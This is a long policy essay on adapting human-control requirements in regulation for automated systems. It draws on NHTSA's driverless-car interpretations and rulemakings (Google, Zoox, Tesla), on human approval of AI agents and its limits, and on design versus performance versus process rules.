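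Experienced users seem to move from approving actions to supervising the agent. This may reflect growing trust, but the study's text suggests that Claude Code's default settings may also be a reason. They required manual approval, so some users may just have been changing a setting they had never liked. Experienced users' interruptions may mean that they watch more carefully, but the figures do not show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

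Having people both monitor an agent and approve its actions might not be as safe as it sounds. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, hypothesizes that people who watch an agent's output and interrupt it review approval requests less closely, but the study did not test this. It did find that only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions, which suggests that most would struggle to find out what they had missed.

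Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. A legal requirement could forbid switching off the prompts, but it would not make people more willing to read them.

### A test for each purpose

A drafter can ask whether a person could achieve each purpose of the human control with the time, information and authority available. Crootof and colleagues similarly think a person might legitimately bear responsibility if they have "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision.

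In 2017 the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* was in a collision after its crew lost track of which station was steering. The ship's touchscreens showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, while nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in the captain's position, who absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the people behind it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which discusses UK and EU law, argues that failures in human-in-the-loop arrangements are often outside the human's control, and urges lawmakers to assign responsibility in ways that avoid "scapegoating".

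Suppose a recruiter has a day to object before an agent's rejections take effect, and the agent rejects 480 applicants a day. Over eight hours, the recruiter has one minute for each applicant if they do nothing else.

| Purpose | Could the recruiter achieve it? |
|---|---|
| Catching errors | Probably not. A minute is enough to skim an application, but not to compare it with the others. |
| Stopping harm in time | Yes, if the recruiter can hold back the whole day's rejections when something looks wrong. |
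| Taking responsibility | Only if the recruiter can also change the agent's criteria or stop using it. |
| Giving people someone to appeal to | Yes, if few applicants appeal and the recruiter can reverse a rejection. |
| Keeping a grave decision in human hands | No, because at this pace the agent is making the decisions. Legislators would have to decide whether a job rejection is grave enough for that to matter. |

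The employer could test whether the recruiter catches errors by adding 20 made-up applicants who plainly meet the criteria to the day's rejections and counting how many the recruiter reinstates. If the recruiter reinstates only three, the employer needs another way to catch errors, even if the recruiter is still the right person to hear appeals.

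## Interpreting old wording to cover an automated system

The easiest way to fix a rule that assumes a person is to keep its wording and read it more broadly. A regulator can do this by letter, without the public consultation that an amendment usually requires. On November 12, 2015, Chris Urmson, the head of Google's self-driving car project, asked NHTSA to interpret a long list of provisions for a car that no human could drive. NHTSA answered in under three months, but it did not propose removing the brake pedal requirement for such cars until 2026.

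### What NHTSA told Google

Google asked NHTSA who counted as the driver. It suggested three interpretations and asked to use different ones for different provisions. NHTSA could treat references to a driver as inapplicable, or take the driver to be either the automated driving system (ADS) or whoever sat in the left front seat.

In its February 4 reply to Google, NHTSA (2016) treated the automated driving system (ADS) as the driver. Nobody in Google's car could fit the official definition of a driver, so the agency interpreted the word as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". Anthony Foxx, then Secretary of Transportation, called this significant but said that manufacturers still had to prove that their cars met the standards, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016).

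The new reading settled only some of Google's requests, because NHTSA applied two further conditions. An interpretation can clarify a rule but not contradict its clear wording. NHTSA also said a manufacturer could not certify a car to a standard unless the agency had some way to check that the car complied.

| Standard | What it requires or measures | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No. 207, seats | A seat for the driver | The reading worked, since an ADS does not need a seat. |
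| No. 110, tyres | An information label on the driver's side of the car | NHTSA took "driver's side" to mean the left. |
| No. 101, controls and displays | Controls the driver can operate and warning lights the driver can see | The ADS counted as the driver, but NHTSA had no test for what an ADS can "see". |
| No. 126, stability control | The car's response when a machine turns the steering wheel | The ADS counted as the driver, but there was no wheel to turn. |
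| No. 108, lights | A headlamp switch worked by the "driver's hand or foot" | The wording ruled out Google's design. |
| No. 135, brakes | A foot control | The wording ruled out Google's design. |

The interpretation worked best where a provision had little to do with driving. Several of the requests NHTSA granted concerned doors, roof pillars and labels, where "driver" only identified the part of the car the rule covered. Where the driver had to see or do something, NHTSA usually said it would need a new test, new wording or both.

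A design could do what NHTSA wanted and still not meet the wording of a rule. Google's turn signals switched off automatically after a turn, and NHTSA agreed that they appeared to do this as it would have intended. But the same provision required a "manually operated control" for cancelling the signal, and the car had none.

### How long an interpretation lasts

NHTSA (2020) withdrew the condition about testing in December 2020, saying that it had misread the law. A manufacturer that took reasonable care could now certify a car even if NHTSA could not run the published test on it. For example, the manufacturer could use simulations to show that a car without a steering wheel met the stability standard. But it still could not certify a car that lacked something a standard expressly required, such as, in NHTSA's example, a brake pedal.

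For almost five years, NHTSA's official view had been stricter than it now thought the law allowed. Some manufacturers had kept certifying cars that NHTSA could not test exactly as its standards were written, while others had felt unable to. In the 2016 letter, NHTSA had warned that it might change or revoke its interpretations, and that they applied only to the design Google had described.

For reasons like these, Scribner (2018) argued in *Comments of the Competitive Enterprise Institute*, a submission from a pro-market think tank, that interpretation letters should only be temporary. NHTSA took a similar view that year, saying that in most instances it would have to amend the standards. But amendments are slow. In 2026 NHTSA was still announcing plans to update the standards for controls, lights, mirrors and stability control, all of which it had told Google ten years earlier would need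 rulemaking.

### When a company does its own interpreting

Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, makes a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, in which passengers sit facing one another. On June 30, 2022, Zoox certified, without an exemption, that the vehicle met every applicable standard. NHTSA had said in both 2016 and 2020 that a car without a foot control did not comply with the brake standard, and Zoox had filed a public comment disagreeing.

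That September, NHTSA ordered Zoox to explain its certification under oath. One of the 20 requests in the *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc* asked whether the vehicle had a driver and, if so, "who or what" the company considered the driver to be.

Zoox (2022) replied that it had tested 20 standards by NHTSA's published procedures, four with minor adjustments and three with its own methods of applying the controls. Where a standard seemed to require equipment for a human driver, Zoox considered the requirement's purpose and how NHTSA had treated new technology in the past.

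The best precedent was a 1999 letter about hybrid cars. The transmission standard, written in 1968, did not allow the starter to work while the car was in gear, but a hybrid may need to restart its engine in traffic. NHTSA read the rule as covering only a start by the driver, because this served the rule's purpose, and said it would update the text later.

So NHTSA had been more flexible with plain wording than its letter to Google might suggest. But reading "foot control" to include a car with no control at all stretches the wording more than limiting a rule about starters to starts by the driver. The hybrid's manufacturer could also rely on a letter from NHTSA, whereas Zoox relied on its own reading of a rule that NHTSA had already interpreted the other way.

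In March 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Zoox had certified its vehicles by using tests it devised itself or by deciding that some standards did not apply (NHTSA, 2023). *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors?* (2025), a Washington Post article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that three NHTSA employees later inspected vehicles in Las Vegas. NHTSA sent Zoox their report in December 2024. It listed apparent noncompliance with eight standards. The vehicles had no brake pedal, rearview mirrors, windshield wipers or defogger.

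Zoox said this equipment made sense only for human drivers, which is reasonable on safety grounds for most of it. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who specialises in automated vehicles, said the findings did not necessarily make the vehicle unsafe, according to the same article. But the inspectors found that the windshield was not made of the required type of glass, which could matter to passengers in a crash whoever is driving. An outside check is useful partly because a company sorting out which rules are obsolete may overlook one that still matters.

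In June 2025 Zoox asked for permission to run the vehicles as a demonstration. The company argued in a footnote to its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) that NHTSA could have settled the matter by interpretation. Zoox wrote that the agency had already accepted that a driver's seat and some manual controls were unnecessary, and that this could be seen as making the remaining requirements ambiguous.

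The argument is fairly good for the standard on controls and displays, because NHTSA agreed in 2016 that the ADS could be the driver under that standard and removed the objection about testing in 2020. It is much weaker for the brake pedal, where the word "driver" was not the obstacle. Zoox's later commercial exemption is consistent with this. NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* lists the eight standards the exemption covers, which include the one for brakes but not the one for controls and displays.

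NHTSA (2025) granted the demonstration exemption on August 4, 2025. Zoox could not keep fare revenue, and it had to cover or remove every statement that the vehicles complied with all the standards. NHTSA closed the investigation the same day. In its closing summary, NHTSA (2025) called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying the vehicles itself when it could have sought an exemption.

It is less clear that the strategy failed. Zoox kept its vehicles on public roads during the investigation and had completed thousands of trips with employees and guests by March 2025. In the Philadelphia Inquirer article, Phil Koopman, an automated-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, described Zoox's approach as "get on the road and ask forgiveness later".

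Tesla has since done something similar on a larger scale. It certified the Cybercab as fully compliant and put the first few into commercial service on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an audit that day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles, and asked, among other things, how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, NHTSA, 2026). Tesla answered NHTSA's 21 questions, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of its answer contains no information. NHTSA's letter to Google, by contrast, is public, so anyone can read the reasoning and object to it.

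### Which words in AI rules can mean a machine

Companies that use AI agents can easily end up in Zoox's position. Suppose a company's regulator-approved procedures say that a "reviewer" must check each safety report. If the company decides on its own that a second agent can be the reviewer, it may be right, but it will find out only when somebody investigates. Asking the regulator first would be safer.

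The answer often depends on how the rule defines its terms. Four words come up frequently:

- **Natural person** means a human being, so it cannot cover a machine.
- **Deployer**, in the EU's AI Act, means a person, company, public authority or other body that uses an AI system under its authority. If an agent calls on another AI system to finish a task, the agent is using that system in the everyday sense, but the deployer is still the company that runs the agent.
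- **Operator** can go either way. In the AI Act it is a collective term for providers, deployers, importers and others in the supply chain, so software cannot be one. In a factory manual that leaves the word undefined, the operator may just be whoever or whatever runs the equipment. NHTSA read "operator" this way in the standard for turn signals.
- **User** sometimes includes machines already. The catalogue of security controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes for federal computer systems defines a user as an individual or a process acting on an individual's behalf. But the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act used "user" for what the final law calls a deployer, which software cannot be.

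Even when a word can mean a machine, the rest of the sentence may make no sense for one, as with "driver" and "hand or foot". The same US security catalogue requires organisations to give users security training. An AI agent may count as a user, but it cannot attend a course on suspicious emails. Testing whether the agent falls for such emails might serve the purpose better, but the requirement as written is for training.

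### A law that named the machine

Legislators can avoid stretching old wording by writing rules that explicitly cover machines, as the drafters of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act did in 1999. The act is a model law that nearly every state has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one "without review or action by an individual". Two such agents can form a contract between the parties that use them, even if no human knew what the agents were doing or looked at the terms.

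Without this provision, a company might have argued that it never agreed to an order because no employee had seen it. The act rules out that argument without treating the software as a person. Its definition of "person" covers individuals, companies and other legal entities, and the official commentary describes an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results.

The drafters also considered what people would lose without a clerk to deal with. Someone who mistakenly ordered 100 shirts instead of 10 could once have phoned to correct the order. Under the act, if the other side's electronic agent gives them no chance to prevent or correct the error, they can back out of the transaction, provided they report the error promptly and do not keep the benefit.

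When the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act defined "electronic agent" in 1999, its drafters mostly had in mind programs that followed preset instructions. But they expected that later programs might act more autonomously, and their commentary invites courts to interpret the definition accordingly. An AI agent that orders office supplies easily fits the definition. If the agent itself makes a mistake, such as ordering from the wrong supplier, the act mostly leaves the outcome to ordinary contract law. The act also covers only transactions, so it would not let an agent make a medical decision that another law reserves for a physician.

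### Duties that lose their holder

Calling a system the operator can leave some of the operator's duties with nobody to perform them. NHTSA's letter to Google contains a small example, involving a standard that requires a seat belt warning at the driver's seat. If the ADS is the driver, the warning is for software, which doesn't need a seat belt, and the passengers may get no warning. NHTSA recommended that Google warn any passenger who was not wearing a belt, but said it would have to amend the standard to make clear how such a car could comply.

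In the letter, NHTSA classed the ADS as "motor vehicle equipment" as well as the driver. A manufacturer is responsible for safety defects in its vehicles, so bad driving by the ADS could still count as a defect for which Google was responsible.

A rule about AI agents may have no such backstop. Suppose a company's rules say that the operator who deletes customer records must check that each request is genuine, have completed privacy training, and answer for any mistakes. If the company declares an agent to be the operator, the agent can check the requests, but the training requirement no longer has a clear meaning, and nobody can discipline or sue the agent.

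In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about refunds on bereavement fares. The airline had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. A rule that explicitly made the chatbot the "operator" could have given the airline a better argument.

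When NHTSA exempted Zoox's robotaxis, it assigned some of a driver's duties to people. The vehicles could operate only while a remote human assistant was on duty and ready to make any of them stop or pull over. NHTSA also required Zoox to train these assistants and monitor their performance.

The company in the example could do the same. Its rule might allow an agent to check and delete records, require that a named manager be able to stop it, and make the company liable for the agent's mistakes as if an employee had made them.

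## Deciding whether to keep, drop, limit or replace a human control

Where a standard plainly demands a device for a human, as the brake standard does, reinterpretation is no help and somebody has to write new text. In 2019 NHTSA set out four ways to treat a required manual control:

- Keep it in every vehicle, if every vehicle needs it to be safe, even though some automated vehicles would then carry redundant equipment.
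- Drop or change it for every vehicle, if none needs it any longer.
- Limit it to vehicles that a person can drive, if only those need it.
- Replace it in vehicles that nobody can drive, if they need a different device to do the same job, and leave the old requirement in force for the rest.

NHTSA added that some standards rest on specific laws, which could narrow its choice.

The hardest choice is usually between limiting a control and replacing it. A control can become useless in a driverless car even though its function is still needed, and a drafter who looks only at the control will miss that.

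### What NHTSA has done so far

NHTSA has used these options in one final rule, published in March 2022, and in five proposals in 2026. None of the proposals appears to have become final by early December 2026.

| Standard | Change for vehicles without manual driving controls | Option | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 crash protection standards | No occupant protection needed in vehicles designed to carry nobody | Limit | Final, March 2022 |
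| No. 102, gear display | No display needed | Limit | Proposed, March 2026 |
| Nos. 103 and 104, windshields | Neither standard applies | Limit | Proposed, March 2026 |
| No. 110, tyre placard | Placard may go on the left side | Keep, with new wording | Proposed, April 2026 |
| No. 135, brakes | No pedal, but on-board systems must work the brakes | Limit and replace | Proposed, June 2026 |
| No. 108, lamps | Fewer manual controls; optional cyan lights | Limit, plus a new permission | Announced, October 2026 |

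The 2022 rule exempts vehicles with no cabin, such as delivery robots, which have no occupants for an airbag to protect. It also defines manual driving controls, and the later proposals build on that definition. The term covers controls placed where an occupant can use them to continuously steer the vehicle or manage its speed, whether or not anyone is using them. A company therefore cannot avoid the brake standard by telling passengers not to touch the wheel.

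The gear display is an easy case for limiting. It is meant to keep drivers from shifting into the wrong gear or forgetting which one they are in. Software that does the shifting already has this information, and NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) points out that the display would not tell passengers what the car is about to do. The amendment adds "or in a vehicle without manually operated driving controls" to an existing exception.

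The windshield proposal looks similar but would remove more protection. Standards 103 and 104 require wipers, washers and defrosters so that the driver can see out. Under NHTSA (2026), neither standard would apply to cars that a person cannot drive. But an ADS's sensors also need a clear view, and mud or frost can cover a camera as easily as a windshield. NHTSA warns that failing to monitor the sensors and keep them clear could count as a safety defect. It also expects manufacturers to give passengers a safe way to get out, perhaps with sensors that warn them of hazards. However, manufacturers would not have to certify before sale that they had met either expectation.

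NHTSA may have had a good reason not to write a standard for clean sensors yet, since such a standard would need an objective test that works for cars with very different sensors. Still, the job that wipers did for the driver would no longer have a standard.

No proposal keeps a manual driving control in a car that nobody can drive. The nearest case is the tyre placard, a label that the standard requires on the driver's side. Whoever maintains the tyres needs the information regardless of who drives, so NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 110 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) keeps the label. If there is no driver's side, manufacturers can put it on the left, or somewhere else with the agency's approval. NHTSA had told Google in 2016 that "driver's side" could mean the left, so this change mostly adds an existing interpretation to the standard.

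Dropping a requirement for everyone is simplest when something else already serves the same purpose. On June 3, 2026, NHTSA published 14 final rules that removed obsolete text from its regulations, including parts of the standard on roof strength. According to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), NHTSA proposed these changes after updated replacement standards came into use. The changes are separate from NHTSA's work on driverless cars.

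NHTSA announced the lighting proposal on October 23, according to *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026). It would remove unnecessary manual controls, according to *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (Garner-Bunch, 2026). A required hand or foot switch for the headlamps had been one of the obstacles to Google's design. The proposal would also allow blue-green lights that come on only when nobody in the car is expected to watch the road.

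The four options of 2019 do not include allowing a device without requiring it. This approach lets companies try out signal lights under common rules on colour and mounting, but it limits what other people can infer from them. Potter writes in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that a driverless car without the lights would still be legal. A pedestrian who saw no cyan light therefore could not conclude that a human was watching.

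### The brake proposal, clause by clause

Standard No. 135 needed more than a nine-word exception because a driverless car still has to stop. The June 2026 proposal limits some requirements, replaces others and drops one.

The foot pedal, and the hand or foot control for the parking brake, would be required only in vehicles with manual driving controls. An automated car that kept its steering wheel and pedals would still have to meet the old requirements.

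In a car without manual driving controls, on-board systems would have to work both brakes. This rules out a car that can brake only on a signal from outside, for example from a control centre. Such a car could not brake if it lost its connection.

NHTSA also needed a new meaning for "service brake control", because the standard measures stopping distance from the moment someone applies force to that control. It would still mean the pedal in cars that have one, but in cars without one, Crowell explains, it would mean the part that turns the ADS's electronic command into physical braking force, such as a linear actuator (a device that pushes or pulls in a straight line).

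In a car without a brake pedal, stopping distance would be measured from the moment the automated driving system sends the electronic command to brake. NHTSA considers this equivalent to measuring from the moment a driver's foot presses the pedal. The measurement would include any distance the car travels before the brakes respond to the command, which at 100 km/h is nearly three metres if they take a tenth of a second. It would not include the time the system takes to decide to brake, just as the old definition did not include a driver's reaction time.

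The brake warning light, which now has to be in the driver's view, would have to be visible from every seat. According to Sidley, NHTSA tentatively concluded that passengers need the information to decide whether and how to use the car. The agency has also asked whether a message on a phone might work better. The light would no longer have to come on when the parking brake is applied, because the ADS keeps track of that. NHTSA's approach here is much like its approach to the gear display, in that it would require only information passengers can act on.

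For all vehicles, NHTSA would drop the standard's requirement for a friction-type parking brake. The requirement dates from a time when the parking brake might have to serve as the emergency brake. Manufacturers could instead use a mechanical lock in the drivetrain. The parking brake would still have to hold the vehicle for five minutes on a 20% grade, facing uphill or downhill, and stay engaged by purely mechanical means, so that a loss of power could not release it.

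The limits on stopping would stay as they are. According to the trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International, a car with cold brakes must stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres. With hot brakes, it must stop from the same speed within 89 metres in at least one of two consecutive stops. Wheels still may not lock for more than a tenth of a second above 15 km/h.

### Passengers and first responders

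In a footnote to the proposal, NHTSA took no position on how a passenger should be able to make the car stop or how the ADS should respond. It plans to rely on its authority over defects for now and to address the question later in ADS performance standards.

AAMVA, the association of licensing officials, objected to the amendment in its August comment. It wants to keep manual brakes for passengers and first responders, and it asked NHTSA to delay the amendment until the agency has decided how a passenger's stop control and the on-board system should work together. The association pointed out that first responders have long used manual controls to handle vehicles in emergencies. This use was also unplanned, like checking the mirror before getting out, and it was not among the three interests NHTSA identified behind the foot brake in 2019.

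AAMVA makes a good case for some kind of control, but not necessarily for a brake pedal. A firefighter needs a way to keep a crashed robotaxi from rolling away, and a handle on the outside might be easier to reach than a pedal. A passenger who feels ill usually needs the car to pull over somewhere safe, but a pedal might stop it in traffic.

It is also hard to decide who should have the power to override the system. Safe Autonomy (2022), a blog on automated vehicles, asks whether an eight-year-old travelling alone should have that power. Requiring a qualified driver in every car would avoid the problem but exclude many of the people who could benefit most from a self-driving car.

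As a compromise, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, recommended in 2020 that driverless fleet vehicles give passengers an emergency stop function, a way to call for help, or both, according to ANSI (2020), which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States. The group's director compared this to an elevator, where people do not control the car but can stop it and ask for help. The comparison is helpful, but a car stopped on a motorway is not safe, while an elevator stopped between floors usually is. A rule would therefore have to cover where the car stops as well as whether it does.

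AAMVA's most persuasive point is about timing. If NHTSA finalises the proposal as written, it will remove the pedal requirement before anyone has decided what, if anything, should replace it for people other than the driver. However, robotaxis without pedals are already on the road under exemptions, and delaying the amendment would not add pedals to them.

### Ten years to propose a change

NHTSA told Google in February 2016 that it would need to amend the brake standard, and proposed an amendment in June 2026. The agency does not seem to have given a single explanation for the gap, but its record suggests several causes.

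One is research. The Virginia Tech study eventually covered 81 standards, and NHTSA then asked the public for further comments on the published work.

NHTSA took up the crash protection standards first. The three rulemakings it announced in September 2025 for cars without manual controls covered the gear display, windshields and lamps, but not brakes. The brake proposal moved quickly once NHTSA had drafted it. The White House budget office announced on May 6, 2026 that it had received the draft, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *NHTSA Sends FMVSS Update for ADS NPRM to OMB* (2026), and NHTSA published it about seven weeks later.

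Thoroughness was probably part of the problem too. The 2022 rule contained more than 15,000 words of new text. The early 2026 proposals are short, and simpler than the drafts in the Virginia Tech research. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* suggests that this may be because NHTSA wanted to finish quickly. If a few words were enough for the gear display, NHTSA could probably have proposed them years earlier. But for much of that time few companies were close to deploying a car without pedals, so there was less pressure to act.

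Starting with the easy standards also had a drawback. A manufacturer has to certify that a car meets every standard that applies to it, so removing the gear display requirement helps little if the car still fails another standard because it has no brake pedal.

### The four options for AI rules

Suppose an electricity supplier uses an AI agent to correct customers' account records, issue refunds and disconnect people who have not paid. The rules were written for human clerks and require four controls: a way to stop the system, a clerk's approval for each action, a second clerk's review of disconnections, and a notice to the clerk whenever a payment fails.

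The stop function is worth keeping, however good the agent is. It is meant to deal with failures that nobody foresaw, and a low error rate does not rule those out. But the drafter would have to decide who may use it and what should happen next, questions that NHTSA left open for passengers. If the supplier halts the agent partway through a batch of disconnections, somebody has to find out which homes have lost power. The stop should also work without the agent's cooperation, for instance by cancelling its access to the billing system. Parking brakes are required to hold without power for a similar reason.

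Approval of each action needs a different answer for different actions:

- For a corrected spelling in an address, the supplier could drop approval for agents and clerks alike.
- For a refund, where approval is there to catch errors, the rule could replace the clerk with an automated check that the supplier has tested on known mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the automated check blocked far more of them than people did, so a replacement can do much better than the original, at least for that kind of error.
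- For a disconnection, legislators might decide that a person must make the decision, in which case the rule should keep the clerk and give them enough time to read the file.

Limiting approval to refunds that clerks prepare would be a mistake, since nobody would then check the agent's refunds.

The second reviewer is harder to replace because a second review helps only to the extent that the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of wrongful disconnections and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same case only 1% of the time. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first, they may both miss the same 10%, in which case the second check adds nothing. A rule that allowed software to be the second reviewer would need to require independence from the first, and the supplier would have to measure how often both miss the same case.

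Pairing a person with a program does not guarantee that their errors will be independent either. In the Anthropic experiment, the automated check missed 116 commands. People would have caught about 16 of these if their misses had been unrelated to the software's, but they caught only six. This suggests that the commands the software missed were also harder for people to spot.

The notice should go to whoever can use it. When a clerk managed the account, a failed payment gave the clerk a reason to phone the customer. If an agent now manages the account, it needs the information as an input, and a message in the clerk's inbox may go unread. The customer can still act on the notice by paying or disputing the bill before the power goes off. The supplier could send it to the customer, much as NHTSA would move the brake warning light into the passengers' view.

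### Exempting a class or restating the function

A drafter who wants to free automated systems from a human control can either exempt a class of systems or restate the requirement in terms of the control's purpose, so that it covers both people and machines. An exemption might read, "This section does not apply to systems without an operator." A restated requirement might read, "Before disconnecting a customer, the supplier must confirm the debt through a check that is independent of the original decision."

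Exempting a class is faster and clearer than restating the function. NHTSA needed only nine words for the gear display, and an inspector can see whether a car has a steering wheel. Restating a function requires a way to measure whether the system performs it. The brake standard already had a stopping distance, but the windshield standards had no equivalent measure for sensors. Most rules that require human approval have never specified how many errors the person should catch.

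A class exemption for systems without an operator can reward a company for removing the human. Suppose an electricity regulator requires human reviewers to be trained, keep records and handle no more than 50 cases a day, but exempts systems that have no operator. A supplier whose clerk can overrule its AI agent could then avoid all three requirements and save a salary by dismissing the clerk, which would leave its customers less protected.

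The vehicle proposals create a milder version of this incentive. NHTSA maintains that any vehicle with manual driving controls must meet every existing requirement, whatever ADS it has. A robotaxi company that kept a steering wheel and pedals for emergencies would therefore also need the wipers and the gear display, while one that removed the controls would not. This is reasonable for cars, because anyone who might drive needs to see the road. Removing the controls also requires a visible redesign of the car, whereas a company can quickly remove a human reviewer from an AI process and outsiders may never find out.

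A company may also be tempted to add a person who does very little, because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In both cases the company's duties depend on whether a person is present, and it can add or remove that person without improving its decisions. If the rule instead required an independent check of every debt, adding or removing a clerk would not change the supplier's duties to its customers.

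A class exemption is still the better choice when the human's job disappears entirely. For example, a rule that gives clerks a break every two hours has no purpose when software does the work. If part of the job remains, the drafter can exempt the class and add a replacement duty that takes effect the same day. The brake proposal removes the pedal and requires on-board systems to work the brakes, but it includes no replacement duty to cover a passenger who wants to get out.

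## Choosing between design, performance and process requirements

A drafter who knows what should replace a human control still has to decide what form the new requirement will take. The electricity supplier's agent, for example, might destroy customer records that the supplier needs. A regulator could address this hazard with any of three rules:

- **Design requirement:** "The agent's account must not have permission to delete records permanently."
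- **Performance requirement:** "The supplier must be able to restore any lost record within one hour."
- **Process requirement:** "The supplier must identify how its agents could lose records, choose safeguards, test them twice a year and document the results."

A process requirement tells an organisation to plan for, document and manage its risks, and leaves the choice of safeguards to the organisation.

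A design requirement that the agent's account have no permission to delete records is the easiest to enforce, because an inspector only has to look at the account's permissions. But the regulator has to know in advance that the design works, and this one is incomplete, because an agent that cannot delete a record may still be able to overwrite every field with blanks.

The performance requirement also covers overwriting, and the supplier can meet it with backups, an archive or any other method. It depends on a result that someone can measure, preferably before any customer is harmed. That is fairly easy here, since an inspector could delete 50 dummy records and time how long the supplier takes to restore them.

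The process requirement could catch losses the regulator never thought of, such as the agent merging the accounts of two customers with the same name. However, a supplier could also meet it by writing plans that protect nobody. The regulator therefore needs staff who can recognize bad plans and have the power to reject them.

### When each form works

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares process requirements with design and performance requirements. In its framework, the choice depends mainly on how similar the regulated firms are and how easily a regulator can measure results.

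If firms are similar, one design requirement may suit them all. If the regulator can measure the result at a reasonable cost, it can set a performance requirement and let each firm decide how to meet it. A process requirement makes most sense where firms differ and results are hard to measure, as in food processing, where contamination can enter at different points in different plants.

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that AI tools have too many uses, and change too quickly, for one design or one test to suit them all. A design rule can also fail to prevent the harm it targets. If a regulator bans developers from using race as a variable, a model may still learn to discriminate from zip codes that correlate with race.

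Coglianese and Crum still see a place for some fixed rules. They would expect a car's AI-assisted brakes to pass the same test as any other brakes. They also think a regulator might require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when someone asks how to harm themselves.

Some evidence supports process requirements. Coglianese and Crum cite studies finding that toxic air pollution fell in US states that adopted pollution-prevention planning laws, and that foodborne illness declined after food companies had to plan for safety.

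Coglianese and Crum compare this approach to a leash, which works only if a person keeps hold of the other end, so it still relies on a human operator, but in a different role. One of their examples shows how relying on a person can fail. In 2018 an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona at night. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the person who was supposed to take over was allegedly watching television on a phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have called for more testing at night. Reviewing the plan would be a much better use of a person than watching the road, because a reviewer has time to think.

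Governments have widely favoured performance requirements, which let firms innovate and look for cheaper ways to reach the same result. Yet Coglianese's *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017) calls the reasons for preferring them "largely theoretical and conjectural", and researchers have done little to test them. Coglianese advises regulators to look closely at how they would enforce each type of requirement. Enforcement strongly affected the results when New Zealand rewrote its building code and the US rewrote its rules for small aircraft.

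### Leaky buildings in New Zealand

New Zealand's performance-based building code came into force on January 1, 1993, replacing prescriptive rules. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the aim was to help the economy by making it easier for builders to innovate and work efficiently. Many builders innovated by cladding homes and apartment blocks in smooth panels or synthetic stucco, and in the mid-1990s signs appeared that some of these buildings were letting in water.

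The political scientist Peter May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, traced the crisis largely to weak checking. The law did not specify any inspections during construction. Developers could seek approval from the local authority or from a private certifier, whose certificate the authority had to accept. Many certifiers were poorly trained, and neither they nor the authorities could judge how a new cladding system would perform. Developers could also choose to build where the local authority was lenient, and May calls the result a race to the bottom.

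The Hunn Report, an official review, also found that the code itself had no performance objective for providing shelter and too little detail about keeping out moisture. A performance rule covers only the results its drafters remember to state, whereas a design rule can keep rain out even if nobody wrote that down as a goal.

PricewaterhouseCoopers later put the financial liability at NZ$11.3 billion, according to Zuccollo and Hensen (2012).

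May does not think New Zealand's performance-based approach was the origin of the problem. Similar cladding failed in Vancouver and in parts of the United States under more prescriptive codes. Vancouver stopped builders from using it until Canada had updated its code requirements, and the US model codes changed too. May thinks the leaks would still have occurred under New Zealand's old rules, but officials would very likely have dealt with them before they became a crisis. According to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, the regime New Zealand adopted in 2004 was still performance-based, though more conservative.

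### Small aircraft in the United States

The US rewrite has gone better so far and kept a strong outside check. Part 23 of the federal aviation rules covers aeroplanes with up to 19 passengers. In December 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced Part 23's detailed design requirements with broad performance requirements. For example, it condensed 32 rules on the design and placement of instruments and equipment into one, requiring instrument markings to be conspicuous and clearly indicate their function.

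GAO's *Aviation Certification* (2020), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, explains that a manufacturer has to show its design satisfies such a broad rule by using a "means of compliance", a detailed standard that achieves the rule's purpose. The FAA must accept that standard and approve the design before production. Manufacturers can propose their own standards, fall back on the old design rules, or use standards from ASTM International, where companies and regulators write technical standards together. The detailed standards can therefore change with the technology without a change to the broad rule.

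The FAA's checking was slow at first. After accepting a first set of ASTM standards in 2018, it did not accept or reject any others until September 2020. By then, ASTM had issued four updates. One applicant waited two years for full approval of its means of compliance. Some FAA staff also compared designs with the old rules, in case the new approach had led the manufacturer to overlook an important technical detail. Old design rules can still be a useful checklist after a rewrite.

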